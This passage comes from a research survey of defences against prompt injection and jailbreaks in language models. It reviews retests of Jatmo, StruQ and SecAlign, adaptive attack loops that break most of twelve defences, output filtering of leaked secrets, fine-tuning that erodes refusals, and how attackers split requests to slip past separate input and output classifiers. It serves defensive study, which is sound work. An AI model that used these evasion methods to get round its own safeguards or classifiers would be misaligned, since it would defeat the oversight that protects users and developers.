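Suri and McCrae think that the models learned in pretraining to obey commands such as "append" and "rewrite", which are common in programming forums, tutorials and how-to guides, and that fine-tuning on summaries weakened this tendency without removing it. They also report that instructions in another language, or in a mixture of languages, sometimes got through, and that words and formatting associated with programming often made the model abandon the summary and write irrelevant code. The retest would have counted such code as a successful attack only if the answer also contained what the attacker had asked for. Suri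 and McCrae give no separate success rates for these cases, so it is unclear how much each one matters.

The Jatmo paper also reports that the models that wrote better summaries were easier to hijack. The evidence is thin. The three Jatmo models rank in the same order for summary quality and ease of hijacking, but this would happen by chance one time in six. GPT-3.5-Turbo adds a fourth point, but it had instruction tuning, which Jatmo's defence leaves out. Its quality score is also inflated, because the score measures overlap with reference summaries that GPT-3.5 wrote.

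*Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025), which describes 2022 experiments on GPT-3 and other models of that time, also found that more sophisticated models were more susceptible to injection. The Meta SecAlign team saw the same pattern among undefended Llama models. Neither finding concerns single-task models. The retest covers only one task and models that are small by current standards, so it shows that Jatmo can fail but doesn't give a reliable failure rate for larger models or other tasks.

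### Static and adaptive attacks

HouYi normally evolves its injections by repeatedly keeping the ones that work best and altering them. Suri and McCrae replaced much of this process with rewordings prepared in advance, so their test seems closer to a static attack than an adaptive one. A static test can show that a defence stops known attacks, but attackers will usually try something else when those fail.

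*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two senses in which researchers call an attack adaptive. A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and plans around it. An iterative-adaptive attacker sends an attempt, looks at the result and adjusts the next one. One attacker can do both, but a test that includes only one kind of adaptation may miss weaknesses that the other would find.

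*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most adaptive attacks as the same loop. The attacker proposes several candidate attacks, scores how close each came to the goal, and uses the best ones to improve the next proposals. An algorithm, a second language model or a person can generate the proposals.

How well the attacker can score a candidate depends on their access to the model. With full (white-box) access, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how changing a word would affect the output. With less access, the attacker can only send inputs, but receives the probability of each possible next token along with the reply, which is enough to tell whether a failed attempt came closer than the one before. With the least access, the attacker sees only the text of the reply.

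The rival seller has roughly the least access, since they can only post a review, wait for the shop to refresh its summary and read the result. But if the shop used a model with public weights, such as Meta SecAlign, the rival could download a copy and practise on it with full access before posting anything.

An attacker with the least access can still succeed. Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, attacked a type of detector that asks a second model to repeat a secret word, adds the untrusted data and checks the answer. The detector flags the data if the word is missing, on the assumption that an instruction in the data distracted the model. One version, DataSentinel, trains the second model to be easily distracted, which makes ordinary injections easy to spot but also lets an attacker's instruction influence the detector's verdict.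 Without the weights or any automated search, Choudhary and colleagues wrote injections that the detectors caught as little as 1.5% of the time and that achieved their goal up to 88% of the time.

### StruQ and SecAlign with their weights exposed

In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) attacked StruQ and SecAlign with the most access possible, including the model weights and the complete prompt. They concede that it is often unrealistic to assume an attacker knows the whole prompt, but the StruQ and SecAlign teams assumed the same in their own hardest tests.

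Those tests relied heavily on GCG, the attack that uses a model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change. Pandya and colleagues found that, on average, GCG did about as well as a version that picked its candidate changes at random. This suggests GCG's search was not very effective, so its low success rates against SecAlign were weaker evidence of security than they had seemed.

The new attack looks for text that makes the model give more weight to the injected instruction and less to everything around it. It succeeded against SecAlign in up to about 80% of cases, but the rate depended heavily on how much text the attacker could add. On the SecAlign version of Llama 3, it rose from 20% to 72.5% when the limit rose from 20 tokens to 35, and a real attacker could usually add far more. GCG and the new attack together succeeded against StruQ in 38 of 40 cases on one model and 31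 of 40 on the other.

All these rates were measured on the same 40 inputs, with the single goal of making the model begin its answer with a fixed word. An attacker who wanted the model to find and reveal private information could not specify the output in advance. Pandya and colleagues leave that harder problem to later work.

### Twelve defences against persistent attackers

Nasr and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. The team came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, and included Chawin Sitawarin, who had helped design both Jatmo and StruQ. They attacked twelve defences, some against injections and others against jailbreaks, using the methods they thought most likely to work on each.

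In one method, an attacking model made five attempts per session and received the output and score after each. Reinforcement learning then updated the model to favour what had worked. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts and a second model rated the results from 1 to 10, with at most 800 queries per test case. The team also held a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

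| Defence | Aimed at | Approach | Success of automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Injection | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Injection | Repeats the user's request after the data | Over 95% |
| RPO | Jailbreaks | Adds specially optimised text to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | Trains the model | 100% |
| StruQ | Injection | Trains the model | 100% |
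| Meta SecAlign | Injection | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Both | Separate detectors | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Injection | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Injection | Detector with a secret word | Over 80% |
| MELON | Injection | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |

Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. On AgentDojo, the search attack succeeded against Meta SecAlign 96% of the time, compared with 2% for static attacks.

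Those two figures do not measure quite the same thing. The static test gives a prepared injection one chance per case, while the search could make hundreds of attempts and needed only one to work. If every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of succeeding, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p$ at 2%, the chance of at least one success passes one half after 35 attempts. When the search broke Meta SecAlign, it needed a median of 37 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since each builds on earlier ones and a model that ignores one wording may ignore similar ones too. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the jump from 2% to 96% came from making many varied attempts, and that a typical single attempt was quite likely to fail. The median was 14 against the undefended Llama model that Meta SecAlign started from, so the training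 slowed the attacker down.

Many successful injections read like routine office notes, so a detector strict enough to flag them would also flag a lot of legitimate text. PIGuard resisted the attacks better than the other detectors, but it already flagged so much legitimate text that an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

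As a group, people did better than software in the 29 scenarios that the competition and the automated search had in common. Each scenario combined a model, a defence and an agent task. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while in each scenario at least one human participant succeeded. This comparison favours the people, because it sets hundreds of them against a single run of a program. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

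The results also don't fully fit the idea that better models are easier to hijack. Without any added defence, the search broke GPT-5 Mini in 75% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 100%, even though GPT-5 Mini completed more of its ordinary tasks. The team expects that a larger search budget would raise the 75%.

Jatmo was not among the twelve defences, although Nasr and colleagues cite it as an example of a defence that its designers tested only on known attacks. They could not simply have run the same agent tests on it, because a Jatmo model does one job and cannot call tools. In Suri and McCrae's test, a tenth to a quarter of the injections worked even though most were prepared in advance, so an attacker who revised them after each failure would probably do considerably better.

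The team also left out defences that make an agent choose all its actions before it reads untrusted text. An injection that arrives later usually cannot add an action, so their attack would have failed by design in most scenarios. These defences also limit the agent, because many tasks require it to read something before deciding what to do next. When He and colleagues tested one such system, CaMeL, on a small Qwen model, static injections succeeded 1.7% of the time. The agent completed 37% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 44% when undefended.

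### Checking the output in ordinary code

A developer can also leave the model as it is and check its answers before anyone sees them. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, with the user as the attacker. They put three secrets, including an authentication token and a database access code, into a chatbot's system prompt. An attacking model then tried to extract them in up to 500 rounds of ten attempts each. The chatbot and the attacking model both used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters switched off.

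The team compared nine configurations, one with no defence, and counted a response as critical if it revealed all three secrets. An input filter broke first, in round 39. Written rules against revealing credentials lasted until round 49, markers around the user's text until round 84, and a stated ranking of instructions until round 247. Repeating the rules at both ends of the prompt lasted until round 277. In the first 25 rounds, that last defence had only minor leaks, in 0.4% of attempts, so a short test would have made it look almost secure.

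Only the two configurations with output filtering never leaked. The filter is ordinary application code that blocks any response containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, but they also describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would total 30,000. The 15,000 figure may be the count for each configuration.

Secret strings are unusually easy to filter from a model's output because the developer knows exactly which few strings must not appear. The filter only compares characters, so injected instructions can't override it, even if they worked on the model. An input filter has no such short list of strings to block.

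The result is less impressive than the number of attacks suggests, because the filter and the scoring used nearly the same test. Both looked for exact matches with the system prompt. If the model had encoded the token or put gaps between its characters, the filter could have let it through and the scoring would have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that encoded and paraphrased leaks could evade both checks. The attacking model also learned from its scores, so once the filter kept every score at zero, the attacker had no partial successes to build on. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and their paper recommends the company's product.

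With all the defences except the output filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks produced a leak. The worst leak scored 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Revealing any one of the three secrets would have scored 0.3, so these leaks can only have been fragments of instructions or the chatbot's name. Each of these defences had failed alone, but together they protected all three secrets in this run, though this doesn't guarantee that they always would.

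Output filtering protects the review summariser much less. The shop could block the word HACKED, but it can't block "this product is terrible", because an honest summary might say the same thing. Likewise, code can limit a film-review classifier to "positive" and "negative", but it must still allow the "positive" that a studio wants.

### When more training attacks gave a weaker defence

Developers often collect injections that work on their own model and then train it to ignore them. Zorz (November 2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents trained on a bigger collection were easier to hijack. The finding comes from He and colleagues, who compared two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer.

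PISmith and RL-Hammer both train an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever an injection works. He et al. ran both tools against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection to resist injections, and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. The strongest attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's injections in 47.5% of cases and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%.

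They suspect the larger collection contained the same few tricks in different words. Once an attacking model finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards by repeating it. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these depend on wording, so the attacking model can satisfy them by changing some capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The defending model then trains on thousands of versions of one trick and may remain vulnerable to others.

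To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They reduced the descriptions to recurring strategies and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well these accounted for a separate set of attacks. The score for RL-Hammer's strategies levelled off at about 0.2 on Qwen3-4B, and the score for PISmith's stopped improving early. The team's own tool, which earns an extra reward for finding a new strategy, reached about 0.6. A language model also assigned these scores, and nobody has checked them against human judgement.

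The headline result is less certain than it sounds. Each test had only 40 cases, so 47.5% and 27.5% represent 19 and 11 hijacked tasks. Zorz points out that the researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks already worked on them. Three other comparisons used a different model, a different training method or both. The larger collection again gave the weaker defence in two of them, but by only one or two tasks, and it gave the stronger defence in the third by one task.

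"Easier to hijack" also means easier than the copy trained on the other collection. The experiment did not show that enlarging a given collection does harm. The team's own tool produced the largest collection, with 8,299 injections against Qwen3-4B, and training on it gave the lowest hijack rate in every comparison. That fits the view that variety matters more than quantity, although the collections also differed in other ways.

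The full PIPETTE method trains the agent on this more varied collection and teaches it to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, attacks refined over about 250 attempts succeeded 0% to 10% of the time on the three models tested. Before it, the stronger attack had succeeded 92.5% of the time on one of them, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20B.

These are good results, but the attacker was fairly weak. A model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the injections, whereas Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the same kind of search. With the small attacker, the search broke the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign in only 12.5% of cases, compared with the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reached against the larger version. The target models and test cases also differed, so the attacker may not account for the whole gap. We can't yet conclude that PIPETTE would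 withstand the attacks that defeated Meta SecAlign.

The defence also trains the model in a single pass, on injections that worked against the undefended model. Nasr and colleagues say that in image recognition, only training that kept generating new attacks against the model as it changed produced real robustness. For this defence, He and colleagues leave repeated rounds to future work and accept that one pass can't reveal weaknesses that first appear in the hardened model.

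### How often would an ordinary attacker succeed?

Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether each defence could fail, not how hard it was to break, so they gave the attacker ample computing power and knowledge of the defence. This is normal in security research, because a designer can't assume that attackers will lack either. The 96% success rate against Meta SecAlign shows that it provides no guarantee, but it is not an estimate of how many injections would succeed against an email assistant in daily use.

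Most attackers have fewer attempts and less information. Even in the competition, where participants could win prize money and watch the agent's actions live, most submissions failed. In 23 of the 30 published pairings of a model with a defence, fewer than one submission in ten succeeded. These rates are a poor measure of the defences, since many entries came from beginners or from people submitting repeatedly without much thought. In 17 of the 30 pairings, the success rate was higher with the defence than without it. Differences in who took part and how much practice they had may have mattered more than the defences, which probably did not help the attackers.

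A low success rate per attempt can still be dangerous. Someone who sends the same injection to a million email assistants needs it to work on very few of them. Attackers can also share an injection that works, and software can easily make hundreds of attempts. The acceptable rate depends on what the model controls, since a bad summary is easier to fix than a payment to a stranger.

Suppose a rival posts one new injection a week for the review summariser to read, and each has the same independent chance of working. If that chance is about 10%, the average for the two less vulnerable Jatmo models in the retest, the rival would have better than even odds of at least one success within seven weeks. At 0.5%, the rate in the original Jatmo test, the rival would need more than two and a half years to reach the same odds.

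## Why do jailbreaks survive a defence against prompt injection?

An injection defence determines whose instructions a model follows. StruQ and its successors separate the input into a prompt channel and a data channel, and train the model to follow instructions only in the prompt. A jailbreak usually comes from the user, who types it into the prompt channel, so the model treats it as a genuine instruction. Whether the model refuses depends on its safety training, which the defence was not designed to improve.

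Chen and colleagues point out that safety training doesn't stop the job applicant's hidden order to "print 10", because the words themselves are harmless. A defence that checks only which channel a text came through has the opposite weakness. It has to treat all of a user's requests alike, whether the user asks for a bread recipe or for instructions to make a nerve agent.

Combining source and content gives four cases:

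| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| In the trusted prompt | Ordinary use, nothing to stop | Only safety training can stop it |
| Hidden in the data | Only an injection defence can stop it | Either can stop it |

An injection defence therefore blocks jailbreaks that arrive as injections, but not those users type themselves. The table simplifies how real models behave, since some training may help against both attacks.

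### Why safety training fails

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave an influential early explanation in *Jailbroken*, which named two causes. The first is competing objectives. A model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can word a request so that refusing conflicts with the other two. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model's original training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training, so the model may understand a request in an unusual encoding without having learned to refuse it in that form. They argued that larger models would not solve either problem.

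Both causes fit the attacks catalogued since. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that exploit mismatched generalisation by disguising a request as a cipher or a puzzle. Others fill the prompt with examples of an assistant complying, so that the model's tendency to continue a pattern competes with its training to refuse. Wu and colleagues also tested older GPT and DeepSeek models with seven kinds of attack on 510 harmful behaviours. The DeepSeek models partly resisted some automated searches but were more vulnerable to prompts written by people. GPT-4 Turbo was more consistent. Safety training that covered some kinds of wording and missed others would probably produce uneven results like DeepSeek's.

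More recent work looks for refusal inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds on a result it attributes to Arditi and others (2024), that refusal in chat models depends on a single direction among these numbers. If so, one small shift along that direction could weaken refusals on many topics at once.

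Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that safety training mainly controls a late step. The model has already learned from its original training data to represent harmful content, and safety training connects those representations to a refusal. To test this, they took a safety-trained Llama model, damaged its refusals by fine-tuning it on 100 harmless examples, and compared the two versions. At each layer $\ell$ they translated the model's unfinished state into scores for possible next words and calculated a margin for each harmful request $x$:

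$$\text{margin}_\ell(x) = r_\ell(x) - c_\ell(x)$$

Here $r_\ell(x)$ is the highest score at that layer for any word typical of refusals, and $c_\ell(x)$ is the highest for any word typical of compliance. A positive margin means the model leans towards refusing. In the damaged model, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so the margin never became positive.

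Guo and colleagues then made the damaged model start every reply with an apology. This cut the share of harmful requests it answered from 59.6% to 2.1%, without retraining. In a version with much less safety training, the share fell from 85.7% to 34.9%. An apology contains no information about what is harmful, so the model must still have been able to recognise harmful requests.

Copying only the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the margin. This number means little by itself, because almost no computation follows the final layer, so the copied activations nearly determine the output. The smaller effect of copying earlier layers, one at a time, is more informative.

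These experiments studied fine-tuned models, not jailbroken ones, but they suggest how the two causes might differ inside a model. When objectives compete, the model could recognise the harm but still comply because the late step fails to produce a refusal, whereas mismatched generalisation might prevent it from recognising the harm at all.

### What could a jailbreak mean for a single-task model?

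Strictly speaking, nobody can jailbreak a Jatmo model, because its base model has no safety training to bypass. A Jatmo model can still produce harmful text in at least two ways.

One way a model with this defence can still produce harmful text is by doing its assigned task. A translation model will translate French instructions for making a weapon into English, and a summariser will condense an extremist pamphlet. The user must already have the harmful text, so the model adds only convenience. Some of these uses are legitimate, such as translating a threat for a moderator.

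The other way is for the model to abandon its job and continue the text as the base model would. There are signs that this can happen. The Jatmo team suspected it when their translation model became unstable, and in Suri and McCrae's retest, words associated with programming often made the summarisers write code. If a user supplied the beginning of a harmful document and the model reverted in this way, it would have no safety training to stop it from writing the rest.

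Limiting a model to one task may prevent most misuse, because a model that only summarises reviews won't answer questions about explosives. But the developer has also removed the model's refusals, so an attacker who gets it off that task may meet no resistance. The limit seems to be enough protection for a classifier, because ordinary code can reject any output except the permitted labels. For a summariser or translator, it depends on how reliably the model stays on task and how much dangerous knowledge the base model has. Neither the original Jatmo test nor the retest can settle this, because the attackers' goals in both were harmless, such as printing a fixed word.

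A Jatmo model might also learn to refuse a few inputs, because its training answers come from a teacher model that has had safety training. If the teacher declined to summarise some of the examples and the developer left those replies in the dataset, the new model would learn to decline similar inputs. These refusals would be accidental and limited to the kinds of harmful text in the examples.

### Fine-tuning a chat model

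A developer who can't get a suitable base model has to start from a chat model, which, unlike a base model, has already been trained to refuse harmful requests and can lose that behaviour during fine-tuning. Researchers usually measure the loss by sending the fine-tuned model harmful requests without a jailbreak and counting how many it answers.

Qi and others (2023) showed that even harmless training data could weaken refusals. They fine-tuned models on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of requests with helpful answers. *Do as I do (Safely)* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports that after one pass through the data, the model trained on Alpaca complied with 16.1% of a set of harmful instructions, and the one trained on Dolly complied with 12.1%.

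Eiras and colleagues tested whether training on one narrow task would do the same. General datasets train a model to be helpful whatever the request, and the researchers thought this might not carry over to task data with a different structure. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 on seven datasets, including school maths problems, true-or-false questions and unfinished sentences. With each dataset's normal format, the fine-tuned models still complied with none of the harmful instructions. On a second set of harmful questions, they answered fewer than the original model, which had answered 19%. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 complied with only 0.19% of the harmful instructions.

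The same datasets became dangerous when Eiras and colleagues rewrote them to encourage obedience. For six of the seven datasets, the worst version raised compliance with the harmful instructions by at least 25 percentage points. An automatic moderation tool flagged at most 0.61% of the examples in any version. A malicious customer could therefore get such data past a provider's filter, though honest developers seemed to face little risk.

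Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, dispute this. They fine-tuned three chat models on seven harmless tasks, three of which Eiras and colleagues had also used. They found larger losses with a higher learning rate, which makes each training step change the model more. The higher rate usually gave better results on the task too, so an honest developer has a reason to choose it. With the higher rate, the models answered these shares of harmful requests:

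| Model | Before fine-tuning | After translation | After school maths | Average after each of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 12.8% | 14.0% | 31.0% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 9.5% | 16.9% | 15.6% | 19.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 65.5% | 67.5% | 90.3% | 78.8% |

The "before" figures come from one set of harmful requests and the other figures are averages over three sets, so the differences are approximate. Translation is the task closest to the ones in the Jatmo paper, and it seems to have done little harm to Llama or Mistral.

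Other replications also find that training on harmless data weakens refusals, but they differ on the size of the effect. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports weaker refusals in Llama 2 and Mistral after training on maths, code or film reviews labelled by sentiment. Classifying film reviews is also one of Jatmo's tasks. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on maths problems alone substantially weakened the refusals of two models, though less than harmful data did. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary harmless data had a comparatively modest effect.

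The training method probably explains some of the disagreement. When Guo and colleagues adjusted all the weights of Llama 3.1 on 100 Alpaca examples, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. This training was harsh and also cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from 69% to 55%. With LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, the share was 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000. Jatmo needed at most 400 examples per task, so a similar model made by training a chat model with LoRA might keep most of its refusals. However, Guo and colleagues used general data, and training on a single task could have a different effect.

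Training light enough to preserve a model's refusals may also preserve its ability to follow instructions, which injections exploit. In the Jatmo retest, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo followed every injected instruction.

### Restoring lost refusals

The usual remedy is to add examples of refusals to the task data. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite these examples in the style of the task before adding them. Even with their manipulated datasets, compliance with the harmful instructions usually stayed below 5% when rewritten refusals made up 1% of the data. Refusals in their original form worked much less well on the worst dataset, where compliance stayed above 40% even when these refusals made up half the data.

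Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of examples can decide whether this helps at all. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples. When they drew them at random from a collection called Aegis, Llama 3's average fell from 20.2% to 7.5%. Examples from another collection, BeaverTails, raised it to 59.2%, perhaps because some of its answers were poor models of safe behaviour. Their own method, DataRx, gives each example a score:

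$$\text{score}_i = R(x_i, y_i^{\text{safe}}) - R(x_i, y_i^{\text{own}})$$

$R$ measures how closely the model's activations for a request and an answer resemble those for typical refusals. The score compares the example's safe answer $y_i^{\text{safe}}$ with the model's own answer $y_i^{\text{own}}$, so it is highest where the model has the most to learn. Choosing the highest-scoring examples reduced Llama 3's average to 4.3% with Aegis and 13.7% with BeaverTails. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the fall from 59.2% to 13.7%, but the practical gain with BeaverTails was much smaller, because using no safety data gave 20.2%. The safer mixtures also tended to make the models refuse more harmless requests.

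A developer can also repair a model afterwards. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring the rate back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples had damaged the model, and 50 safety examples after training on 5,000 harmless ones. The repair needs so few examples that a developer who starts from a chat model has little excuse for skipping it. But a jailbreak may still work on a model that refuses plain requests again.

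### The same jailbreak in a different context

A developer can change how well a model resists jailbreaks by writing a system prompt, without changing the weights. Park and colleagues took jailbreaks prepared against models with default settings and reran them unchanged after giving the models different personalities. They tested seven open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using three kinds of jailbreak and five system prompts, each based on a standard personality trait such as conscientiousness or extraversion. None of the system prompts mentioned safety.

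In the most extreme case, a system prompt describing a conscientious person raised one jailbreak method's success rate against Llama 2 on 50 harmful requests from a default of 2% to 58%. Another method's success rate against Llama 3.1 fell from 54% to 2% under one of the personalities. Without a jailbreak, the models refused all the harmful requests in every context, so a developer who tried only plain requests would not have noticed these changes.

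Park and colleagues report that at least one personality made the jailbreak more successful in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. This isn't evidence that adding a personality generally weakens a model. If the default were no different from the five personalities, and ties were rare, at least one of the five would beat it in five-sixths of the combinations, or 17 or 18 out of 21. The results show that context matters, but not that any context is safe or unsafe in general, because the same trait helped some attacks and hindered others.

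Ordinary job descriptions had similar effects. Park and colleagues took a model with a default success rate of 14% and tested 15 role prompts that users had shared online. Telling the model to act as a philosophy tutor raised the rate by 50 percentage points, while telling it to act as a performance engineer lowered it by 10.

A simple classifier, trained on the model's activations just before it replied, predicted very well whether individual jailbreaks would work. Across the default and the five personalities, the activations' average position along the classifier's axis had a correlation of 0.94 with the jailbreak success rate. Some of this correlation is expected, because the classifier was trained on outcomes from those same six contexts. On the role prompts, which were not in its training data, the correlation was 0.61. This fits the idea that context moves a model nearer to or further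 from refusing, but it doesn't prove that this movement causes the change in success rate.

A developer may therefore learn little about the finished application from a model maker's jailbreak test under default settings. An injection defence doesn't help, because the developer writes the system prompt and the model is supposed to follow it.

### Separate classifiers

Since safety training can fail in many ways, some companies also check conversations with separate classifiers. Anthropic, whose system is the best documented, writes a "constitution", a list of what is and isn't allowed. The list might allow help with chemistry homework but not with making a chemical weapon. Anthropic uses the constitution to generate artificial conversations, which train the classifiers to recognise forbidden content, whoever asked for it.

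In the first version, one classifier read the user's input and another read the model's output. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in tests. They also increased computing costs by 23.7% and raised the share of harmless requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. When the company offered rewards for breaking the system, participants found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a field.

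Attackers exploited the separation between the two classifiers. They could scatter a harmful request through an innocent-looking input, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the input. Such tricks also make the model less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this on a test of advanced science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74%, but it scored 32% and 49% under two of these attacks. The gap between those two scores suggests that attackers could find tricks that reduce the model's capability even less.

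Cunningham and colleagues made three changes. They replaced the input classifier and the output classifier with an "exchange" classifier, which reads the output together with the input. To save money, they put a cheaper classifier in front of it, so that the expensive one sees only suspicious conversations. Finally, they replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the main model calculates anyway. After each token $t$, the probe estimates the probability that the conversation is harmful:

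$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations, $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to the larger classifier, and the final verdict combined both scores.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the versions by having people try to extract answers to eight dangerous questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

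| System | Computing cost, relative to separate classifiers | Serious attacks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is the clearest result. According to Anthropic, the final system needs about 1% of the computing used to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original. The improvement in security is less certain because the number of serious attacks is so small. If the final system were as vulnerable as the two-stage version without a probe, testers would still have found at most one serious attack about half the time.

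Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in more than 1,700 hours. Paid testers also found none for the two-stage version without a probe, but experts outside the paid programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. As with injection defences, a persistent, adaptive attacker is a harder test than a fixed number of attempts.

Classifiers remained central to Anthropic's newer models. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* recounts that the company released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version without some of its strict safeguards, and that the US government restricted Fable within days. A jailbreak had prompted the restrictions. By July 1 both models were available again, and a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked that technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's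 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure covers a technique Anthropic already knew about, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

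A developer could put a similar classifier around a single-task model, including one built from a base model that has no refusals of its own. The classifier could block harmful text without identifying whether it came from a jailbreak, an injection or a lapse into free writing. But the rules in Cunningham and colleagues' tests covered only weapons, so the shop would have to write its own rules to keep toxic language out of its review summaries. A translation service for moderators would have a harder problem, because such a classifier would block the text its users need translated. The classifier could also add proportionally more compute to a small model. Anthropic's external classifier is itself a language model, which uses little compute compared with Claude Opus but might be larger than the summariser it protects.

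## Can small changes to the input still make a single-task model answer wrongly?

A single-task model learns what to answer from examples, and a classifier placed around it learns what to block in the same way. Both will be wrong about some inputs, and an attacker can search for those inputs to make adversarial examples.

### The formal statement

Let $F$ be the single-task model, $x$ an input and $y(x)$ the right answer for that input. Let $S(x)$ be the set of edited versions of $x$ that the attacker may use, such as every version with at most ten words replaced by synonyms. The attacker looks for

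$$x' \in S(x) \quad \text{such that} \quad y(x') = y(x) \quad \text{and} \quad F(x') \neq F(x)$$

Testers normally start from inputs that the model gets right, so that $F(x) = y(x)$ and any change of answer is an error. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether an error came from the attack or from ordinary weakness at the task. The success rate also depends on $S(x)$, so a rate for swapping synonyms can't be compared directly with one for adding meaningless characters to the end of a text.

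This statement doesn't depend on instructions, because $F$ can be any function that assigns answers to inputs, including one that has never processed language. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that small changes to the input can cause wrong answers even in linear classifiers, which only add up weighted features. Jatmo removes a model's tendency to follow instructions, but the model still has to give an answer for every possible review after training on a few hundred.

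### A review that changes sides

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives every word a weight, adds up the weights and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. It receives the review "A gripping thriller with a superb cast, though slow at times." The weights below are invented, and any word not listed has a weight of zero.

| Word in the review | Weight | Near-synonym | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
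| gripping | +1.4 | absorbing | +0.3 |
| superb | +1.6 | first-rate | +0.5 |
| though | −0.4 | | |
| slow | −1.3 | | |

The original review scores $1.4 + 1.6 - 0.4 - 1.3 = 1.3$, so the classifier labels it positive. Replacing only one word of praise with its near-synonym lowers the score by 1.1, to 0.2, which is still positive. Replacing both gives $0.3 + 0.5 - 0.4 - 1.3 = -0.9$, so the classifier labels the review negative, although a reader would see the same favourable opinion in both versions.

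A classifier could easily learn such weights. If "absorbing" was rare in its training reviews, or appeared about equally often in good and bad ones, the classifier would learn little positive weight for the word. A language model is far more complicated, because the effect of each word depends on the words around it. But it also learns from a particular set of examples, so two words that mean the same to a reader can affect its answer differently.

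### From images to words

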